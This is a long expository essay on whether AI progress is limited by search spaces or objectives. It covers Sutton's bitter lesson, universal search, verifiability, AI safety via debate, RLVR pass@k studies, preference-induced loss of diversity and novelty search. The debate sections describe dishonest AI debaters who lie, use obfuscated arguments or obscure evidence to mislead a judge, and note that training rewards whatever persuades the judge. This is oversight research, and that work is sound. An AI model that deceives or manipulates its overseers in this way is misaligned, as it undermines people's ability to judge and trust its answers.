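Sutton's essay, which started the exchange, is the best-known argument for general methods and draws on four fields. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition in which statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers used to look for edges and generalised cylinders, and now use neural networks with very little of that built in.

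Sutton argues that in each field, built-in knowledge helped at first, progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from methods that could use more computation. He thinks this happens because researchers plan as though computing power were fixed, while its cost keeps falling exponentially. He concludes that they should build in only the methods of discovery and use those to find the rest.

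The essay doesn't discuss where objectives come from. In all four fields, an objective already existed. The rules decide who won a game, a transcript shows whether a program transcribed a sentence correctly, and people can label what is in a photograph. Sutton could reasonably take the objective for granted in those cases, but that makes them poor evidence about novels. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, makes a related complaint about language. She argues that information is freely available in games. With language, developers can generate extra examples to teach a model the format of a summary, but people have to keep supplying the facts.

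Michael Nielsen, in a set of notes, questions the essay's chess example. Deep Blue, the 1997 program, examined about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. One feature, which was critical in the second game against Kasparov, gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file when the pawn blocking that file could capture an enemy pawn. Nielsen also complains that Sutton gives no timescale when he claims that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997.

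Like Shannon's points for pieces, Deep Blue's much longer list of features scored unfinished games. This human knowledge therefore went into the objective and did not change the space of legal moves. AlphaZero succeeded without these features, which supports Sutton's view that people need not write such estimates by hand, but AlphaZero still needed the rules to score finished games.

### Searching through every program

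The claim that a fully general space is enough has a mathematical version. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure, now called universal search, that looks through all possible programs for one that outputs a solution. Like McCarthy's enumeration, it needs a test for solutions, but it divides the available time among programs more efficiently.

In round k, the procedure runs every program of length l ≤ k bits for 2^(k−l) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's time. No program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that round k takes at most 2^k steps in total. If a program of length l finds and checks a solution in t steps, it has enough time to finish in the first round where 2^(k−l) is at least t. The rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps in total.

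Nobody needs to know in advance which program will succeed. The slowdown factor also stays the same as the problem grows. If some short program can factorise large numbers quickly, universal search can too, and its slowdown relative to that program is no greater for thousand-digit numbers than for ten-digit ones.

The search is slow because of the factor 2^l. Ignoring the factor of 4, a solving program of 20 bits makes the search about a million times slower than running that program directly, so one second becomes 12 days. At 100 bits, which is only 12 or 13 characters of ordinary text, one second becomes about 10^30 seconds, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

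The choice of representation still affects search time through the program length l. If a language has a short command for a concept that the solution needs, the solving program is shorter, and every bit saved halves the search time. Theorists can ignore this because switching between general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one into the other. In practice the choice matters, because a 1,000-bit translator may multiply the search time by 2^1000.

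Similar arithmetic applies to a search among ordinary candidates. Suppose that one candidate in 2^40 is acceptable. Blind search then needs about 1.1 trillion evaluations on average, while a proposal distribution that raises the odds to one in a thousand needs about a thousand. If a program evaluates each candidate in a millisecond, blind search takes 35 years and the guided search takes one second. If a person has to read each candidate for a minute, the times are two million years and 17 hours. The space and the objective are the same in both searches, but the proposal distribution reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of about 2^30, as much as knowing 30 of the 40 binary digits that pick out a good candidate.

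AlphaZero got that knowledge from the results of its own games. In Go it could start learning immediately, because even when two players move at random, one of them wins. If only one candidate in 2^40 passed a pass-or-fail test, a program would have nothing to learn from for about a trillion attempts. Optimisation therefore needs a measure of partial success to converge, and McCarthy's enumeration had none.

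### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem against general search methods. David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved it in 1997, showed that any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

If exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, is good, testing them in that order finds it after one, two or three tests, so the average over the three cases is two. Every other order has the same average. More generally, when every assignment of scores counts equally, the scores seen so far give no information about the remaining candidates, so a method that moves towards better scores does no better on average than one that moves towards worse ones.

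But nearly all of those assignments are patternless. With 2^40 candidates and a pass-or-fail score, there are 2^(2^40) assignments, and most can't be described in much less space than the full list of scores, which would take up about 137 gigabytes. The objectives people care about do have patterns. Changing one comma in a good novel usually leaves it good, whereas under a typical assignment the altered novel would be no more likely to pass than a random string.

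The theorem shows that a search can beat blind testing only if it somehow suits its objective, which both sides can accept. It does not show that general methods fail on the problems people have. Someone who thinks the space is the difficulty would build the fit into the representation, while Sutton would have the program learn it. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either approach, and it doesn't help with subjects where nobody has specified how to score the candidates.

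### Wei's claim about verification

If the objective is the main difficulty, AI should progress fastest where a good one is available. The AI researcher Jason Wei made roughly this claim in 2025. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he proposes that how easily developers can train AI for a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five properties that matter:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
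- checking a solution takes a few seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them

A sudoku takes a while to solve but only moments to check, while some other tasks take longer to check than to do. Wei points out that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. People can also make a task easier to check by doing work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a maths competition or tests for a program.

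A novel does badly on this list. Readers disagree about which novels are good, and a 100,000-token novel takes hours to read. A reward model would make the check fast, though not necessarily accurate.

Wei gives no measurements to support the word "proportional". His evidence is that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and have so far been solved. But he also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. His sample therefore contains very few hard-to-verify tasks and can't show how much slower progress on them is. The claim is plausible mainly because a fast and accurate check allows many training updates that each carry a lot of information.

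Wei's fifth property, a continuous reward, deserves more weight than he gives it. Most benchmarks only pass or fail each answer, and Wei says that averaging over many problems still gives one. This works only if the program solves some of them, so it doesn't help with a single unsolved problem. That difficulty doesn't arise in one of his own examples, where Google's AlphaEvolve searches for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Every arrangement that fits has an outer hexagon of some size, so the program can always compare two arrangements by that size.

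### Debate as a manufactured objective

Some researchers have tried to create an objective for questions that have no such check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed turning a question into a game, so that people could supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated to judge directly. Two AI debaters each answer the question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so the debaters can train by self-play. After training, users can take the answers without the debate.

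This would turn almost any arguable question into a game with equally strong opponents and a definite winner. Irving and colleagues compare it to Go, where a novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is the best one but can watch two copies of the program play on from it and count the score at the end.

Their everyday example is choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything relevant to the choice. The full case is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. If both sides choose the replies that most damage the other's case, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

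To find out how far this could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class called P. If a model proposes a solution x and H only checks it, the questions are those in NP, where the answer is yes if some x makes H(q, x) true. If a second model may then object with y, the condition becomes

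∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

meaning that some x survives every possible y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, debate with optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

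Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 180 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 180, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. She then has to split that half, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. The same debate about the numbers below 2^100 takes 100 rounds, although there are more than 10^30 of them.

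The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally. With human judges, the proposal also depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They present this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings.

The honest debater may also need far too much computation, since Bob can identify the wrong half only if he knows the true counts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework assumed the honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many.

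*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another problem, obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. A debater on the wrong side gives a long, complicated chain of reasoning, and the honest debater can't find a short rebuttal. Philosophy seems especially prone to this, because a reader can be fairly sure that an argument is flawed without being able to say which step is wrong.

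The rules of debate suit some subjects better than others. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's points, which works for a proof because one bad step invalidates it. But the case that a novel is good usually combines many weak considerations, and one clumsy chapter doesn't refute it. Irving and colleagues suggest that in such arguments debaters should state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence. They add that people often find these arguments hard to judge.

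### Experiments on debate

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few lit pixels. Given six at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing three pixels each, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest player won on an image only if it beat all nine possible wrong digits, which it did on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the two figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to choose its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

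The permitted moves mattered too. Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players could reveal only lit pixels. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be lit, but the game had no such move. Although the players had a clear objective and ran 10,000 simulations per move, the permitted moves still made some true answers impossible to establish.

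Experiments with text have given more mixed results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a short story they had limited time to read. Michael and colleagues used the same set of questions in 2023 and found that debate did help. They attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who couldn't see the story at all, and the judges' freedom to question the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also hid the story from the judge, and reports that training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate. This experiment is the closest of the three to AlphaZero's loop, with a judge's verdict in place of the rules of Go.

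Other researchers have compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three such comparisons from 2023 and 2024. Judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In consultancies with human judges, many errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

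In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two language models, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, judged claims about Covid and climate. Consultants raised the judges' accuracy more than debate did when they were right, but lowered it sharply when they were confidently wrong. Debate's effect was steadier, especially for the smaller model, although GPT-4o's accuracy varied with the order of the speakers.

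A judge may be accurate after a debate partly because of what it already knew, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also measured beliefs beforehand. It covers five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models as judges, all concerning ten scientific and technological discoveries. The people corrected their judgments, but the results for models were less consistent. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = .068). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if debate had no effect. Neither result is strong evidence alone, because 40 experiments would produce about two p-values below .05 even if debate had no effect. But if the difference between the models is real, two judges that were about equally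 accurate beforehand would reward different behaviour in training.

All these experiments tested debate on questions with known answers, which researchers needed to score the judges. Such questions already have an objective, so they are a reasonable place to start, but they leave out most of philosophy and all of literary merit. On a question without an answer key, training would reward whatever persuades the judge. Irving and colleagues worried that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better ones, or teaching people to judge better. Those remedies make sense for questions of fact, but a majority vote on which of two novels is better would measure what one panel prefers after hearing the arguments, and another panel might prefer the other novel.

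## The view that training on human work marks out the good region

Nobody has written down a rule for good novels, but on a third view, a program can learn roughly where worthwhile work lies from the many novels, proofs, essays and reviews that people have written. Nobody would then have to define the region or score its contents by hand. The main evidence is that language models trained on human text nearly always write something readable, whereas a thousand tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary are gibberish.

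### How next-token training finds the region

A language model's training loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that a human author actually wrote next. This average is the cross-entropy. If p(x) is the probability that a human author continues with token x, and q(x) is the model's probability for it, then

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

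The first part, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is the entropy of human writing, which is how unpredictable it would be even to a perfect predictor. The second part, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), is the model's divergence from human writing, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the human ones exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose that after a certain phrase people write "door" half the time and "window" the other half, but the model gives "door" 0.9 and "window" 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.20 nats. The entropy of the text accounts for 0.69 of this and the divergence for 0.51. Training can reduce only the divergence. Nobody knows the exact entropy of human writing, so developers can't tell how much of the total loss they could still remove.

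The loss is lowest when q equals p, so training moves the model towards writing what people write, as often as they write it. Nobody has to define a sentence, a sonnet or an argument, because the examples contain that information. Even if a learning system can approximate the region of good work only as well as its loss function describes it, this loss describes much of that region without a theory of literature.

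An illustrative calculation shows how much training can narrow the search space. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 possible strings of 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4,699. Suppose a trained model has a loss of 2 nats per token, which makes it about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing evenly among e² ≈ 7.4 tokens instead of 50,000. A typical text of 1,000 tokens then has a probability of about e^−2,000 under the model. Since probabilities add up to one, there can be only about e^2,000 such texts, or 10^869.

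The loss therefore rules out all but one in every 10^3,830 strings. The remaining strings still far outnumber the roughly 10^360 games of Go, and no program could go through them one at a time.

A program that samples doesn't have to go through every text, though. The number of attempts it needs depends on how common good texts are in the region, whether the region holds 10^9 texts or 10^869. The region's size matters when only a few texts are acceptable. A particular text of typical probability would turn up about once in 10^869 samples, so a model has little chance of producing one specific long proof, though it may easily produce a good short story because many different stories would be acceptable.

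### Why calibration matters to the count

The count of 10^869 uses the model's loss on human text to estimate how varied the model's own output is. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a 30% probability appear in human text about 30% of the time, and so on for every other probability. A calibrated model's average loss equals the entropy of its output.

The model that gives "door" the higher probability is not calibrated. If a text has 1,000 such choices, each independent of the others, there are 2^1,000 ≈ 10^301 possible texts, and people would write all of them equally often. Applying the same formula to the model's loss of 1.20 gives 10^523, which is more than the number of possible texts. The model's own entropy is only 0.33 nats per choice, so its output concentrates on about 10^141 texts, and it would almost never produce most of what people write.

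A calibrated model can also cover too many texts. If human text had an entropy of 1.5 nats per token, there would be about 10^651 human-like texts of 1,000 tokens, and nearly all of the model's 10^869 texts would be ones that people are very unlikely to write.

Overconfidence is a practical problem for chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found evidence that these models give too much probability to some valid tokens and too little to the rest. The count above therefore suits a pretrained model better than the chat models most people use.

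### Likeness, merit, truth and novelty

The training loss measures only how well a model fits existing text, so it gives a token in a great novel no more weight than a token in an advertisement. A model that matched the distribution of its training text exactly would write good and bad stories in the same proportions as the people who wrote that text. Developers can shift those proportions by choosing the training text, even limiting it to one author's books, but then they are supplying their own objective.

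Text can also resemble human work without being true, because a common misconception is a likely continuation of many sentences. Resemblance often conflicts with novelty. A page copied from a famous book may have a very low loss because it appears many times in the training data, while an original metaphor has a high loss because few people have written anything like it. Random tokens have a high loss too, so a program can't find originality by looking for improbable text.

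*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on merit. The researchers asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, and compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, based on the probability each model assigned to the answers. The scores matched the ratings much less closely when the comparison covered only answers of similar quality. The same happened with reward models and with language models acting as judges. Some of this drop is statistical, since correlations usually shrink when the range of quality does. But a program choosing between two competent stories has to make this kind of comparison.

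### Pretrained models as proposal distributions

A pretrained model can play much the same role in a search as a policy network does in a Go program. It generates whole proofs, programs or paragraphs one token at a time, and something else has to judge which are good.

A model that has learned only to predict what mathematicians write resembles the Go network trained on human games more than the policy AlphaZero learned from self-play. It will therefore also reproduce mathematicians' typical mistakes.

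The simplest way to search with such a model is to sample many answers and check each one. If each attempt solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, a model succeeds at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time. With p = 0.0001, it does so only 2.5% of the time. The model's probabilities therefore determine what a search is likely to find within a given budget, even with a perfect verifier.

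Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks to improve the proposals. The model attempts a problem several times, often eight, and a program checks each final answer against a known one or runs the code the model wrote. Training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. This is close to the AlphaZero loop, with an answer key in place of the rules of the game. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR widens the region a model can reach or only makes the model better at finding solutions it could already reach.

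### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after RLVR on tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters (weights). With one attempt per problem, the RLVR models did better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

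The same thing happened during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had made the model more reliable on some problems it could already solve and unable to solve others.

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand. The base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the RLVR model's solutions, and these looked like solutions the base model was already likely to write. That test used only two competition problems, so it is fairly weak evidence by itself.

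By contrast, a model trained by distillation, on solutions written by a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This suggests that training on text from outside a model's region can expand that region, and that RLVR was more limited because the model was learning from its own attempts.

However, the distinction between widening and sharpening depends on how many attempts one allows. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so in principle it can already write every solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. An untrained AlphaZero could also have played a perfect game of chess by luck, but nobody would say that training merely sharpened its play. A limit of 128 or 1,024 attempts is a reasonable but arbitrary way to decide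 whether a solution counts as new.

### Replies and later measurements

Liu and colleagues replied in 2025 with ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and attributed the base models' late lead to insufficient reinforcement learning in the models tested. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted gains and losses separately across several models. RLVR brought some problems within reach, but at the sampling budgets they used, more problems lost all their verified solutions than gained a first one. In some models, token choices became more varied while final answers became less varied.

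Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its estimated pass@256 is within about 10^−15 of 1. Further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers more alike. They overstate this slightly, because a model with a true success rate of only 1% has about an 8% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%, which training could still improve. But most updates probably go to problems that the model would have solved anyway, given enough attempts.

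Chen and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but more became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This is better evidence of widening than the ordinary training runs, because the experiment removed most of the updates that had been hiding the gains.

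The most careful test of the crossover itself is Yang (2026), *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Base models tend to write longer solutions, and a solution that hits the token limit counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit it in 30.6% of attempts, compared with 2.0% for ProRL. With a limit of about 32,000, the base model's rate fell to 5.6%. A tight limit can therefore hide or reverse a crossover, or create a false one.

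Yang also required statistical evidence both that an RLVR model was ahead at some number of attempts and that it was behind at a larger number. Of nine public models at the usual token limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after correcting for multiple tests. The crossovers could still be real. Many may be too small to establish with 1,000 problems, and Yang's problems also differed from those in the Minerva benchmark, where Yue and colleagues had found the gap of about 9 points.

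Two crossovers held up on 1,060 competition problems with the longer limit and 128 attempts each. ProRL fell behind its base model somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts, and another 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, did so between 11 and 61. The data did not support a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. ProRL's training therefore did not remove the effect, although we would expect it to if too little training were the whole explanation.

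The losses came from a small group of problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Across the models, RLVR improved success on hard problems on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model had solved, the trained model became stuck on a wrong answer, usually the same one each time. It still failed on most of these problems when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

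Most of the rarely solved problems became easier, whereas a general tendency to sharpen would have made them all harder. RLVR seems to make many solutions much easier to find while losing a few almost completely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also places the risk of loss among problems that a base model solves only occasionally, and tries to limit it by anchoring training to the base model on those problems. The method is meant to protect existing solutions rather than find new ones.

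Yang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under controlled conditions and tested it on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. All four RLVR runs fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout, like the distilled model in the earlier study.

The effect of model size is still unclear. Yang's supported losses were all in the smallest models, whereas *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in smaller models and that by 32 billion parameters its advantage is only more efficient sampling. The two used different comparisons, so they may not conflict. These models are also small by current standards, so extrapolating to the largest systems would be risky.

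A search program that can check only ten answers should almost certainly use the RLVR model. One that can check thousands may do better to divide its attempts between that model and the base model, since each solves some problems that the other doesn't. Either way, the program needs a verifier, and none is available for a poem or a philosophical essay.

### How preferences can narrow the region

For work without a verifier, developers usually train on human preferences. People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the language model to score well. This adds an objective that next-token training lacks, but the new objective may also reward likeness to human work, as next-token training already does.

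Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text. They model the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term.) Preference training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best policy under that rule is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

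π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose people find two jokes equally funny, but the base model is three times as likely to tell the first. With no bias, γ is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.19, γ is 4 and the odds become 3^4 = 81 to 1, so the model tells the first joke nearly 99% of the time.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a data set in which people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, which gave an α of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but not that all of the preference is a bias. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised, which would make it more helpful without making it more correct.

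Even unbiased rewards can reduce variety. A model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that varies among ten correct answers, so maximising reward doesn't preserve the other nine. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the standard objective can concentrate much of a model's probability on single outputs for this reason.

If narrowing reduced a model's entropy from 2 nats per token to 1, the region of 1,000-token texts would shrink from 10^869 to 10^434. That would help a search if the discarded texts were mostly bad. But when many answers are equally good, the search loses good candidates without any benefit.

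### How alike the outputs are

Jiang and colleagues measured the result on 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Their main comparison used 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, answers from a single model to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

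Running several models is an obvious way to widen the set of proposals in a search, but the similarity between models limits how much this helps. *Artificial Hivemind* does not establish the cause of that similarity. Models may resemble each other because they learned from the same text, because developers trained them on similar preferences, or because some learned from other models' output.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think the measurements exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared their results only with the similarity between answers to different prompts, which is about 0.11. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they will be more similar than that no matter who wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as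 time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

In one of the original examples, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and saw two groups of answers, built around a river and a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled 2,150 answers from 43 of those models. The river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, alongside many rarer images. Of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time drew some of the least varied answers.

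Many people have compared time to a river, so a model that had learned human writing perfectly would often do the same. Neither study compared the models with human answers, although Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The example could therefore show that the models fail to match human variety or that they reproduce human habits. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who hopes to find a new metaphor by sampling.

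Comparing one model at different stages of training gives better evidence about the cause. Zhang and colleagues used versions of Tulu, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to continue poems, and scored the results for diversity. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and 10.8% after preference training. Preference training roughly halved the remaining diversity, which supports their account, but more than two-thirds of the total loss came before it. Some of that early loss may be harmless, since part of a base model's diversity comes from the different ways it fails to follow instructions.

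*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews research that points to both stages. In one study, supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. Another study traced one model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. A small set of examples can evidently narrow a model's fiction without any bias among raters.

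### Remedies and what they recover

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which changes how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. This made extreme repetition less common, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one had shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt instead. Their method, verbalized sampling, prompts a model for several answers and the probability of each, on the theory that such a list will resemble the base model's range of answers. In creative writing, it increased measured diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over requesting one answer at a time. On the Tulu model after preference training, it kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, against 23.8% with ordinary prompts. Quality, as scored by another language model,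 stayed about the same on the poem task.

They also asked people how different pairs of outputs were, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| What the prompt asks for | Jokes | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.74 |
| A list of answers | 2.93 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| A list with probabilities | 3.01 | 2.39 | 3.06 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 1,000 answers, GPT-4o covered 94.1% of the valid ones when asked for all of them and 92.2% with a verbalized-sampling prompt. A small Llama model covered 96.5% and 97.8%, respectively.

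There is also reason to doubt that the stated probabilities guide what a model writes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. One of its prompts states that the model chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs and includes an instruction to match a target distribution instead.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five other prompts, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify also fell, from 48% to about 35% with the strongest prompts. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, an increase that was not statistically significant, so the added variety may be largely in the wording.

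A verbalized sampling prompt can also request only unlikely answers, such as those with a stated probability below 10%, and diversity rises as that threshold falls. This gives a search more varied stories to choose from, but a low probability doesn't show that a story is good, so someone still has to read the stories to judge their quality.

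## The view that the search should have no fixed objective

Wei's account of verifiable tasks and the proposals for debate share the assumption that a search does better the more closely its score tracks the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that this is often false for ambitious goals. A score for nearness to the goal rewards results that resemble it, but the intermediate results that lead there, which they call stepping stones, may not resemble it at all.

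Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive when following it leads a search away from the solution. One of their examples is the finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube, so the way out is to push them together first. A program that scored each movement by the distance between the fingers would reject that push, which is the only first movement that works.

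A common remedy is to break the goal into a series of easier tasks, each with its own score. This requires the designer to know the stepping stones beforehand, which may be possible for a robot learning to walk but is much less likely for a theorem nobody knows how to prove.

### Novelty search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the high scorers. Novelty search keeps this cycle but changes the score:

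1. The program runs each candidate and records what it does as a list of numbers, the behaviour description. For a robot in a maze, this could be the coordinates of the point where it stops.
2. It measures how far this description is from those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates.
3. The candidate's novelty score is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours.
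4. If the score is above a threshold, the candidate joins the archive.
5. The program makes altered copies of the candidates with the highest scores and starts again.

In symbols, the score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. Suppose k is 3 and dist is the squared distance between stopping points. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3, while one that stops 10, 10 and 20 units from them scores 200. The archive discourages the search from returning to places it has already been.

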